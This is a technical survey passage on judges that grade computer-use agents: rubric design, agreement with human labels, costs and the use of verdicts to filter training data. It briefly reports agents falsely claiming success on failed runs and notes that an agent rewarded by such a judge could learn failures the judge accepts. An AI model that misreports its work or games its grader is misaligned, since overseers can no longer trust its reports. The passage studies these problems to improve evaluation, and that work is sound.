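| Criterion | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the right flights | 2 | 2 |
| Find out whether direct flights exist | 7 | 7 |
| Report the price of a window seat (only if they exist) | 1 | 4 |

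Direct flights existed, so all three criteria apply and the score is 10/13, or 0.77. Rosset and colleagues count 0.8 or more as a process success, so this run falls just short. If there had been no direct flights, the third criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9/9. Without the rule that drops inapplicable criteria, the agent would have scored 9/13, or 0.69, in that case and failed for not reporting a price that didn't exist.

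### Invented and cascading criteria

The early rubrics often included requirements that the user had never mentioned, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. In one task, the user asked for a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and songs on Spotify by any of the performers. The early rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent earned five of nine points (0.56) and failed. The new rubric left out those three items, and the same run earned five of six points (0.83) and passed.

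A second fault is that an agent can lose points several times for one mistake. In another task, the agent had to list the members of NSYNC and Backstreet Boys, find the one with the longest last name, and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. Under the new rules, it loses points for choosing the wrong singer but gets full credit for looking up that singer's net worth. Without this change, an early mistake could make a mostly competent run look as bad as one where the agent did nothing right.

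The early versions also used a single model call to write and score the rubric. The model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met, so it now writes the rubric without seeing the run.

The disadvantage is that the model writes the rubric without knowing what was possible, and steps 5 and 6 exist largely to correct for this. The verifier in *VeriCUA* instead writes its rubric after inspecting the machine or the recording. That should make the criteria more realistic, but it risks bringing back the bias towards whatever the agent did. No study has compared the two orders on the same runs.

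Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics account for about half of the verifier's improvement in kappa during development. They call this estimate anecdotal.

### Why there are two verdicts

Suppose the agent finds the right face wash, but Amazon requires a login to add it to the cart, and the user gave the agent no password. The agent reports this and stops. It gets full marks for process because it did everything it could, but the outcome is a failure because the user has no face wash.

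The Universal Verifier gives both a process score and an outcome verdict. With only the outcome verdict, a developer might train the agent to avoid a sensible sequence of actions because a login page blocked it, while a benchmark that used only the process score would credit the agent with purchases it never made. The process score covers only what the agent controls, so login walls, CAPTCHAs, sold-out products and closed businesses don't reduce it. Choosing the wrong product, ignoring an available filter or giving up after one attempt does. If the agent gets around an obstacle and delivers a correct result, the outcome is also a success.

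The two verdicts can also differ when nothing blocks the agent, because the process score is an average. An agent that makes one fatal mistake can still earn over 80% of the points. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with office documents, where a wrong headline figure barely lowered the total. The outcome verdict limits this problem because a good score on the other criteria can't make up for a wrong final answer.

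### How well it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on *CUAVerifierBench*, which they published with it and describe as the first benchmark with human labels for both process and outcome. All the runs in the benchmark are by Fara-7B. Microsoft's experts labelled 140 runs on tasks from the company's WebTailBench collection. Annotators managed by Browserbase labelled the other 106, on tasks from the set of 300 that WebJudge's developers assembled.

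The table compares each judge's outcome verdicts with these labels. It includes the judges from WebVoyager and WebJudge, with their usual models and with GPT-5.2, the main model in the Universal Verifier. "False accept" is the share of failures the judge accepted, and "false reject" is the share of successes it rejected.

| Judge | Kappa (140 runs) | False accept | False reject | Kappa (106 runs) | False accept | False reject |
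|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the fewest false acceptances on both sets, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful runs.

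For the 106 runs that Browserbase's own annotators labelled, the published rates imply that more than a third of the runs the verifier accepted were failures. By those rates, only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded, and the verifier accepted about 12 of them, along with about seven (8%) of the 89 failures. These results don't support Browserbase's claims that the false positive rate is essentially zero and that when the verifier reports a success, "it's because it actually did." On Microsoft's 140 runs, more than half of which succeeded, almost every accepted run was a real success. Browserbase sells a grading tool that uses the verifier, so it has a commercial interest in describing it favourably.

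The 106 runs are probably a better guide to how the verifier would do on new tasks, because its developers used the 140 to compare versions of it. But both samples are small. The 106 runs include only 17 successes, so the true share of successes that the verifier rejects could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 53%. In the 140 runs, the verifier wrongly accepted one of 59 failures, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%.

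The labels also favour the verifier. The results for the 106 runs use the verdicts annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasoning. Against their earlier, blind verdicts, the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had judged successful and agreed with the annotators much less than they agreed with each other. Rosset and colleagues' claim that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other therefore depends on the later verdicts. Even in the blind stage, the annotators worked from the verifier's list of criteria, so they could easily have overlooked any requirement it omitted.

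The experts who labelled the 140 runs followed guidelines that Rosset and colleagues wrote. The verifier's prompts contain the same rules, so its verdicts would probably match another team's labels less often. Microsoft's *Fara-7B* repository, which hosts the public data, lists 154 runs in this set instead of 140, each with a single reviewer. At the error rate estimated earlier for one careful reader, around a tenth of such labels could be wrong.

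### Is it the method or the model?

GPT-5.2 made the older judges stricter without bringing them close to the Universal Verifier's kappa. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the design. Another of their experiments gives this further support. They ran the Universal Verifier with several different models on the 140 runs:

| Model | Kappa | False accept | False reject |
|---|---|---|---|
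| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 36% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 0.59 | 15% | 25% |
| o3 | 0.72 | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 7% | 21% |

With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier's kappa is 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. With o4-mini, it is 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. The design therefore helps, but the very low rate of false acceptances depends on GPT-5.2, which was also unusually strict among OSReward's judges. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier accepts more than a third of the failures.

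A developer can therefore choose a model to suit the purpose. GPT-5 accepts a few more failures than GPT-5.2 but rejects fewer successes, which is probably better for scoring a benchmark. GPT-5.2 may be better for filtering training data, where keeping out more failures can justify losing some successful runs.

It is less clear which part of the design matters. Rosset and colleagues credit the verifier's screenshot selection, but they don't report a version with the same rubric and simpler selection. OSReward's judges barely changed when they received different screenshots. The two findings are compatible if a model makes little use of extra screenshots until it has a specific question to answer from each one. In that case, the rubric would account for much of the screenshots' usefulness.

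### Re-scoring older results

Rosset and colleagues also used the verifier to re-score runs by Fara-7B and a GPT-5-based agent on three benchmarks. The table gives success rates according to each benchmark's own judge and the Universal Verifier.

| Benchmark | Agent | Own judge | Process success | Outcome success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
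| Online-Mind2Web (WebJudge's tasks) | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web (WebJudge's tasks) | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager halves under a stricter judge, and its gap with the GPT-5 agent grows from 16 points to 33, because a lenient judge inflates a weak agent's score the most.

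The Universal Verifier's outcome rates are probably too low, though, since it rejects so many successes. Correcting Fara-7B's 37.9% with the error rates from the 140 labelled runs raises it to about 55%, and using the rates from the 106 runs raises it to about 49%. Both are still well below the 74.6% from WebVoyager's judge.

The same correction for the GPT-5 agent gives a success rate of about 104%, which is impossible. The verifier must therefore accept a larger share of that agent's successes on WebVoyager than of Fara-7B's successes in the labelled sets. The WebVoyager tasks may be easier to judge, or a stronger agent may leave clearer evidence of what it did. Either way, the error rates from *CUAVerifierBench* don't apply to every agent and benchmark, and nobody has published the human labels for the GPT-5 agent's runs needed to measure the difference.

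### Using the scores for training

Strictness does less harm in filtering, where a developer can replace a rejected run. To test this use, Rosset and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on runs that different filters had accepted, keeping the number of runs the same for each filter:

| Filter | Online-Mind2Web, 3,000 runs | WebVoyager, 3,000 runs | Online-Mind2Web, 9,000 runs | WebVoyager, 9,000 runs |
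|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's older verifier | 20% | 41% | 25% | 46% |
| Process score | 28% | 45% | 29% | 52% |
| Outcome verdict | 24% | 44% | 29% | 49% |

Both new filters beat the old one, and the process score did at least as well as the outcome verdict in every column. This surprised Rosset and colleagues, who suggest that the 80% threshold lets in slightly imperfect runs that the model can learn from. The process filter also keeps runs in which the agent worked well but a website blocked it, so it may provide more varied examples. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so differences of three or four points may be partly due to chance.

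The table compares equal numbers of accepted runs. When a filter accepts fewer runs, the developer has to collect more to reach 3,000, and the table doesn't show how many more. If the verifier tends to reject one kind of success, the training data will also contain too few of that kind, however many runs the developer collects.

Microsoft has since used the process score to filter training data for Fara-1.5. Awadallah and colleagues kept runs on live websites only if they scored at least 0.8 and passed two other judges, one for wasted steps and one for whether the agent had consulted the user when it should have. The 9-billion-parameter version completed 63.4% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 34.1% for Fara-7B. The new agent also had a better starting model and learned from a stronger teacher, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the verifier.

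Browserbase calls the system the first verifier accurate enough to trust as a reward model, but the filtering experiment doesn't test that claim. In reinforcement learning, the agent would get no reward for nearly a third of its successes, and it could learn to fail in ways the verifier accepts.

### An AI agent as the designer

Rosset spent three weeks and 32 experiments developing the verifier. The researchers then tested whether Claude Code, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, could do the same work. In one test, they deleted all the verifier's prompts but left the code and a description of the design principles. The agent repeatedly rewrote the prompts, ran the verifier on the 140 labelled runs and checked the results. It had to raise kappa without increasing the false positive rate, and the system undid any change that broke this rule. A second agent checked that the first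 wasn't copying test examples into the prompts.

The agent finished in about a day, or 5% of the time the expert took, and Rosset and colleagues put the result at 70% of expert quality. Its kappa levelled off at about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert. That ratio is nearer 80%, so the 70% must come from another calculation.

The agent mostly fixed one failure at a time, by adjusting a threshold or tightening a phrase. Rosset looked for what the failures had in common. After seeing the verifier reject runs over trivial points, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, he added a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures. Rules like this produced the largest increases in agreement.

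In the other test, the agent started from the expert's finished version and improved on it. Its most useful change was to the code, which now gives the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome. If that score is 95% or more, the model has to name a specific critical problem before it can fail the run. Another change was to ask whether a reasonable user would call the output useful, which corrected more than ten wrong rejections.

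The size of the improvement is uncertain. With identical prompts, kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across repeated measurements. The agent first discarded one set of changes because kappa had fallen, then adopted them after a repeat measurement showed that the earlier, higher score was due to chance. All of this work also used the same 140 runs, so some of the gain may not extend to new ones.

More recent models have been tested on a narrower job, writing a program that checks one task. In *VerifierBench* (2026), the best of 19 models, Kimi K3, wrote programs that accepted 79.5% of correct solutions and rejected 97.5% of wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra was close behind, with 78.3% and 97.5%. Like the Universal Verifier, these programs err mainly by rejecting correct work. *Veritas* (2026), which covers command-line and customer-service tasks among others, reports the same pattern in generated verifiers.

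### Moving it to desktops and phones

Despite the Universal Verifier's name, its published results cover only web tasks. Fara-7B averages about 16 steps per task, so even the verifier's ability to judge long runs has had little testing against human labels.

Parts of the Universal Verifier should transfer easily to desktop agents, because any instruction can have a rubric and a desktop agent can meet obstacles that aren't its fault. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) adopts several of the ideas for runs in graphical interfaces generally, including writing criteria before scoring and separating the agent's errors from the environment's.

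The verifier's treatment of evidence is a bigger problem. On a website, most of what the user asked for appears on a page, so a claim with no support in the screenshots is suspicious. On a desktop, the result of correct work may never appear on screen, such as the size of an image compressed in GIMP. A verifier that treats unsupported claims as inventions would reject good work, and the Universal Verifier already rejects too much.

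*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* gives some idea of how much rubrics help other judges. Its judge sorts tasks into eight kinds, each with a general rubric, and adds at most two criteria from the instruction. This limit is meant to prevent invented requirements. The table compares the judge's average accuracy across eight models with that of two methods that don't use task-specific rubrics.

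| Platform | ZeroGUI | OS-Themis | Task-adaptive rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 83.0% | 84.1% | 87.9% |
| Android | 81.1% | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| Ubuntu | 86.0% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Windows | 83.1% | 81.2% | 83.5% |
| macOS | 95.1% | 89.4% | 95.1% |

The rubrics beat the better of the other two methods by nearly four points on the web, but by less than one point on Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and they tied with ZeroGUI on macOS. This rubric system is simpler than the Universal Verifier, and the three methods also choose screenshots differently. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that the Universal Verifier's lead over older judges would be as large on a desktop.

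For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues at Microsoft built six websites, including an email service and a calendar, whose databases they could read. After each run that should change something, software lists every database row that differs from the starting state, and a model decides whether the changes are exactly what the user asked for. The team reports that this gives less noisy labels than the Universal Verifier, and prefers it whenever a task can be built on one of its own sites.

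## AgentHorizon: long desktop tasks and judges that use tools

One recording in AgentHorizon shows someone designing a logo on a Mac with two graphics programs, Inkscape and GIMP. The instruction specifies a triangular accent, but partway through the 115 steps the person draws a pentagon. The later steps, which include recolouring the shape and exporting the design, all look right. A judge can catch the error only by comparing the shape with the instruction.

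Lù and colleagues released this benchmark in October 2026 to test judges on long desktop tasks, which the Universal Verifier's published results don't cover.

### Making failures by swapping recordings

The person who drew the pentagon was following a different instruction. Professional annotators wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions that differ in one important requirement, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Lù and colleagues then paired each recording with both instructions, making it a candidate success for its own instruction and a candidate failure for the other.

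The recordings total 166 hours and cover Windows, macOS and Linux. The median item has 121 steps, the longest has 358, and most tasks use exactly two applications. After the researchers removed pairs whose instructions meant the same thing, 425 pairs (850 recordings) remained. Reviewers confirmed all 850 swapped combinations as failures but accepted only 523 of the matched ones as successes.

The 327 recordings that reviewers left out of the successes still appear among the failures, so a judge might reject some of them for sloppy work without detecting the swapped requirement. One test suggests that judges don't do this often. Without the instruction, the open model Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 519 of 524 items, including all 273 failures, so it rejected none of the failures for sloppy work.

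Lù and colleagues sort the failures into three types:

| Type | What went wrong | All failures | Failures in the hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | The main objective is not achieved, so the user has to start again | 273 | 48 |
| Bad side effect | The goal is achieved, but an unrequested action causes harm, risk or clean-up work | 232 | 107 |
| Misunderstanding | The work misreads a detail, but a small correction fixes it | 339 | 142 |

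Six more failures have no type.

The researchers set aside 162 items for development. To find the difficult ones among the other 1,211, they had three open models judge each item eight times. An item went into the hard split if at most 18 of its 24 verdicts were right. The hard split has 227 successes and 301 failures, and the other 683 items form the simple split. Critical mistakes make up 43% of the failures in the simple split but 16% in the hard one, so the three models noticed missed objectives more easily than unwanted extras or misread details.

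### The same models with and without tools

A direct judge in this test receives the instruction, the actions and a shrunken screenshot for every step in one request. For some models, the researchers merged every four screenshots into one image to save space.

An agentic judge receives a folder, opens a text file with the instruction and the list of actions, and then chooses which screenshots to look at. It works inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages how much of the record the model keeps in view. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses from model developers, while OpenCode and OpenHands are open harnesses that work with many models.

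The table shows results for the hard split, in percent. Each cell gives balanced accuracy, then success recall and fail recall in brackets.

| Model | Direct | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 (56.4 / 80.7) | 80.9 (71.8 / 90.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 (70.0 / 84.7) | 77.7 (65.6 / 89.7) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 (85.9 / 47.2) | 69.2 (67.4 / 71.1) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 (93.8 / 61.5) | 70.4 (75.3 / 65.4) |
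| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 (95.2 / 43.9) | 64.6 (77.1 / 52.2) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 (63.0 / 57.1) | 46.8 (61.7 / 31.9) |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12 points and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7. Claude Opus 4.7, which the researchers tested only with tools, scored 76.0%.

The hard split probably makes Qwen with tools look worse than it is. Three open models working with tools selected the items, and one was an older Qwen, so the split contains the kind of mistake that such judges make. Lù and colleagues found that the judges' ranking hardly changed when any one of the three models defined the split alone, but that test can't reveal a bias that all three share.

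Combining the two splits avoids the problem. The published figures imply that, across all 1,211 items, Qwen 3.6 27B loses about five points with tools, while GPT-5.5 gains about ten. Qwen reaches about 88.5% without tools, and GPT-5.5 reaches about 87% with them. That gap is too small to show which judge is better, but a developer could reasonably choose Qwen, which is free.

### Why tools help some judges and hurt others

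The comparison changes several things at once, including the harness and probably the size of the screenshots, so it can't show which of them matters. The harness alone can make a large difference. GPT-5.5 scored 3.7 points lower in OpenCode than in Codex. Qwen 3.6 27B scored about the same in both, but only 51.2% in OpenHands.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SeekJudge* that too many screenshots in one request make a judge lenient. They took 123 runs in which a single screenshot is enough to decide the verdict and always gave that screenshot to a small direct judge. As they added other screenshots from the same run, precision fell from 56% to 45% and recall rose slightly. Adding images of noise instead did not lower the judge's score. The judge seems to have treated screenshots of plausible work as evidence of success.

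This could explain why the direct Qwen judges accepted nearly all the valid work in AgentHorizon but also many of the failures. With tools, the Qwen judges looked at only about six screenshots per recording. They rejected a few more failures but also many more successes, perhaps because they never opened the screenshot that showed the result.

GPT-5.5 was already strict as a direct judge, and may have rejected valid work because it couldn't read small text in the shrunken screenshots. With tools, it judged both successes and failures more accurately. It opened about 12 screenshots on average, a tenth of a typical recording. Gemma 4 31B opened one, the minimum the prompt required, and must have judged mostly from the list of actions. But opening more screenshots isn't enough to judge well, since Claude Haiku 4.5 opened slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7 and scored 24 points lower.

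Wan and colleagues also ran a more controlled test of whether looking things up helps a judge. Their judge starts with a text timeline of what each action did and can then ask a second model questions about individual screenshots. With the same two models throughout, allowing these questions raised the judge's F1 score on whole runs from 72.6% to 74.9%. The gain is modest, but a difference in harness can't explain it.

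Tools can also give a judge access to evidence outside the recording. *AJ-Bench* (2026) reports an average F1 gain of 0.13 when judges can use tools to examine the agent's environment. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends combining the recording with direct inspection of the machine. AgentHorizon's judges have only the screenshots and actions, so they can search the recording more carefully but can't open the exported logo.

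The benchmark *WeaveBench* (2026) already has a tool-using judge as its official grader. The judge, GPT-5.5, opens the files that the agent produced and investigates suspicious parts of the run. A co-author still spot-checked every verdict.

### Rejecting valid work

GPT-5.5 with tools rejected 90.0% of the hard failures but accepted only 71.8% of the hard successes. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted even fewer of the hard successes. The open models mostly erred the other way, by accepting failures. As a direct judge, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B accepted 95.2% of the successes and more than half of the failures.

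GPT-5.5 was similarly strict in Wan and colleagues' test of 278 difficult runs. Using Codex, it had 87.2% precision and 70.3% recall, while a human expert who saw the same evidence had 80.3% precision and 84.1% recall.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of tasks as hard as these. With GPT-5.5 using tools as the judge, the measured success rate would be 35%, and 83% of the accepted runs would be real successes. With the direct Qwen 3.6 27B judge, the measured rate would be 61%, and only 62% of the accepted runs would be real successes. GPT-5.5 is the better choice for filtering training data, although it would discard more than a quarter of the successful runs.

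Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. An item with a wrong label looks difficult because a judge that gets it right disagrees with the label. If 3% of the 1,211 labels were wrong and the judges usually judged those 36 items correctly, most of them would end up in the hard split and make up nearly 7% of it.

Lù and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly accepting one run and wrongly rejecting another. In the first recording, someone completes a project-management task in Trello and Slack but also posts to a channel that the whole organisation can read. GPT-5.5 rejected this run. Claude rejected the second run because it judged a copy of a code project to be in the wrong folder.

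The researchers conclude that judges often overlook side effects, because even GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict and the right failure type for only 24.1% of bad side effects. But this measure also counts a judge as wrong if it rejects the run and calls the problem a misunderstanding. GPT-5.5 accepted only about 30 failures in the hard split, so it must have rejected at least 77 of the 107 bad side effects there. It usually recognised that something was wrong but often chose the wrong label.

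### What a verdict costs

The researchers' appendix gives the average use of resources per recording for each agentic judge:

| Judge | Tool calls | Screenshots opened | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 18.6 | 11.9 | 514,000 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.2 | 30.2 | 1,393,000 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 9.2 | 7.8 | 554,000 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Codex | 20.0 | 8.4 | 324,000 | $0.11 |
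| Qwen 3.6 27B, OpenCode | 8.1 | 6.0 | 243,000 | no API fee |

Qwen has no fee per request because the researchers ran it on their own hardware, though that hardware also costs money. They name runtime as a second measure of efficiency but publish no times. An agentic judge can make up to two dozen tool calls, most of which depend on earlier ones, so it could easily delay a training run.

At 40 cents each, the 51,200 verdicts in the modest training run described earlier would cost about $20,700. That is far less than human checking would cost, but it is a lot for a judge that would reject more than a quarter of successful attempts at tasks this hard.

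### Do swapped recordings resemble real failures?

A swapped recording is a useful test because the researchers know which requirement it violates. The person in it worked competently, so a judge can't catch the violation just by looking for error messages or unfinished work. The recording also resembles a real kind of failure, in which an agent misreads one detail and does the rest well.

But the people in AgentHorizon wrote no reasoning and no closing message, so a judge has no false account to believe. Real agents usually claim success, even when they fail. In *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms that warn when an agent is failing, a strong agent ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming the task was complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that false claims of success make up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion on AppWorld, a set of personal-app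 tasks.

This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 is so strict here, although it was fairly balanced on the agent-made runs that Sun and colleagues used. Its 90.0% fail recall therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often it would catch an agent's false claims.

Other kinds of failure are missing too, including the loops, crashes, stalls and gradual drift away from the task that Lù and colleagues mention. These matter especially for weaker agents. *CURA* also tested a 7-billion-parameter agent, and 147 of its runs reached the 100-step limit.

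The images matter more in these recordings than they usually do in agent-made runs. With the instruction and the actions but no screenshots, Qwen 3.6 27B had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. With the instruction and only the final screenshot, it did no better than chance, at 49.1%. A judge therefore has to follow the work through the recording, which makes AgentHorizon a good test of whether a judge can find evidence. It can't test whether a judge resists a persuasive agent, but adding an invented claim of success to half of the swapped recordings would be an easy way to test that.

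### Judging every step

A judge that reads a long run carefully could report more than a single final verdict. *OSWorld-Pro*, which researchers at NVIDIA released in September 2026, tests whether judges can follow an agent's progress step by step. It has 305 Linux tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order.

For each step, annotators answer four questions:

1. Which subgoal is the agent working on?
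2. Is that subgoal feasible on this machine?
3. Did the step make visible progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it?

Suppose the user wants a new slide titled "Closing remarks" at the end of a presentation. When the agent clicks the New Slide button, it is working on the subgoal of creating the slide. The step counts as progress if the click has a useful effect, and as completion only if the slide now exists. Checking the slide again counts as neither, unless the check reveals a problem.

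The 67,264 labels took over 5,000 hours, or more than 16 hours per run. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers, and if the two disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator had to revise the work. Agreement was very high, with kappas of 0.987 for the subgoal, 0.847 for feasibility, 0.869 for progress and 0.940 for completion. The narrow questions and detailed rules probably help people agree.

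The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used no tools. It received the whole run in one request, including the agent's reasoning and a screenshot for every step, and answered all four questions for each step. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so the rarer answer counts equally. The human figures come from the independent reviewers.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
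|---|---|---|
| Subgoal | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Feasible | 61.9% | 91.6% |
| Progress | 74.7% | 94.1% |
| Completed | 94.3% | 97.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly as good as a person at recognising when the agent has completed a subgoal. By the end of a run, it has the right completion status for 94.1% of the subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. It costs about 82 cents per run. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, reaches 91.2% for five cents.

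These results are surprisingly good for a direct judge, given how poorly GPT-5.5 did on AgentHorizon without tools. The newer model may explain some of the difference. The *OSWorld-Pro* judge also gets a list of subgoals, so it has specific things to check, and it must answer for every step, so it can't skip the middle of the run. The runs are also shorter, averaging 55 steps.

The judge is much worse at recognising that a subgoal is impossible. A judge that always answered "feasible" would have a macro-F1 of about 46%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score is closer to that than to a person's. Annotators marked 15.3% of steps as infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. The researchers say the question is difficult because an option that seems to be missing may be in a menu that the agent hasn't opened.

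### What a final verdict hides

A script that checks only the finished file gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first of nine subgoals and to one that fails at the last. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the *OSWorld-Pro* tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 74.8%. But Claude Opus 5 completed only 85.6% of the individual subgoals, compared with 93.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two agents fail about equally often, but GPT-5.6 Sol seems to get further before failing.

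That comparison needs some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol was judging itself. The researchers are less worried about favouritism because four other models beat it on whole tasks, but a biased judge can still rank a better agent above its own model. On individual subgoals, the three GPT-5.6 models take the top three places.

Step verdicts also show where an agent wastes time. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the task. The final verdict would be only that the run succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 4.9 steps per completed subgoal, and the open model MiniMax M3 averages 21.2.

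Developers can use the type of action that fails to work out what to fix. Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's click steps make progress, compared with 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. The researchers found that MiniMax M3 often has a clear plan but misses the target, for example by clicking beside the button when it tries to close a window, so better planning wouldn't help much with these errors.

Agents also differ in how long they pursue a subgoal that can't be completed. Claude Opus 5 spends an average of 9.5 steps on one, Claude Sonnet 5 spends 39.8 and MiniMax M3 spends 80.7.

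These comparisons rely on a judge whose verdicts on progress are much less accurate than its verdicts on completion. The human labels work out to one run per task, so nobody has measured the judge's error rate separately for each of the 14 agents. The judge's errors are very unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in clicking, but they could explain a difference of a few points.

### Finding the step that went wrong

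Wan and colleagues also ask judges the harder question of whether each step was a mistake. People labelled all 5,634 steps in the 278 runs, and only about 500 were errors. The best judge caught 43% of them, and slightly more than half of the steps it flagged were not errors, giving it an F1 score of 45.7%. Letting this judge ask about individual screenshots raised its F1 by seven points, a larger gain than when it judged whole runs.

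Judges are much better at recognising that an agent has reached a milestone than at finding the step where it went wrong. This may be partly because a completed subgoal usually leaves a visible result, while a wrong click can look harmless until much later.

Even unreliable step verdicts may be useful in training if their errors average out. Wan and colleagues trained a small agent on presentation tasks, using their own judge for the rewards. The agent's success rate on test tasks was 33.6% when they rewarded it with a score for the whole run, and 38.8% when they added the average of the step scores. But when they also rewarded each step according to its own score, the effect across six settings ranged from a loss of ten points to a gain of ten. Rewarding each step separately exposes the agent to every wrong verdict, without averaging to reduce the effect.

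## OS-Shepherd: making model verdicts cheap enough for training

Judging all 1,019 OSReward runs once costs about $45 with GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus 4.8, Sun and colleagues give two figures, $86 in a table and about $100 in the text. Each verdict costs less than ten cents, which is affordable for a benchmark, but training needs far more verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in their modest training run would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 or $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, and most projects need many such runs.

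They therefore trained two small judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, on verdicts from larger models. Judging the same training run with the 9B model, which has nine billion parameters, would cost about $68 at roughly the price a commercial host would charge for a model of that size. A lab that runs the model itself pays only for its own hardware.

| Judge | All 1,019 runs | 51,200 verdicts | Hard set: success recall | Fail recall | Balanced accuracy |
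|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86–100 | about $4,000 | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $45 | about $2,300 | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | $2.17 | about $110 | 79.1% | 46.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | about $100 | 86.0% | 44.4% | 65.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | about $68 | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% |

OS-Shepherd-9B compares less favorably with other cheap judges than with expensive ones. Sun and colleagues' claim that it leads every similarly priced judge on the hard set holds for accuracy but not for balanced accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash has higher balanced accuracy and costs only about $30 more per training run. OS-Shepherd-9B rejects more of the hard failures, but it also rejects more of the hard successes. Whether that is a good trade depends on how each kind of error affects an agent in training.

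Judging also takes time. Wan and colleagues trained an agent with their own 9-billion-parameter judge, SeekJudge, and found that each round of interaction took 58.5 seconds, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, mostly waiting for verdicts. Having the judge process screenshots while the agent was still working cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds.

### Labelling by agreement

Sun and colleagues wanted about a hundred times as many training labels as OSReward has, too many for people to supply. They collected runs by agents from five model families and added runs from existing open collections, which account for nearly half of the verdicts. Several strong judges assessed each run using different selections of screenshots, such as the last five, or the first and the last two. This produced 321,631 verdicts, about four per run. A run entered the training set only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous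 and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the runs passed this filter, leaving about 70,000.

The team could discard disputed runs, so requiring judges to agree was more useful here than a majority vote, which barely beats the best single judge. On OSReward, two top judges disagree on about 14% of runs and are both wrong on about 3%. Discarding the disputed runs would leave about 4% of the remaining labels wrong, compared with about 10% for one judge.

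The remaining errors are those the judges share, typically failed runs that entered the training set because every judge marked them as successes. A 4% error rate would mean nearly 3,900 wrong labels among the 96,600 training samples. The true figure could be lower, because most runs had more than two verdicts. Sun and colleagues say the labels proved reliable in practice but report no error rate. They could get one with little extra work by applying the same filter to the 1,019 runs that people have already labelled.

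The filter also removes many of the runs that would be most useful for training a judge. Judges tend to disagree on ambiguous runs, so these make up a smaller share of the training set than they would of a developer's own runs.

### Two stages of training

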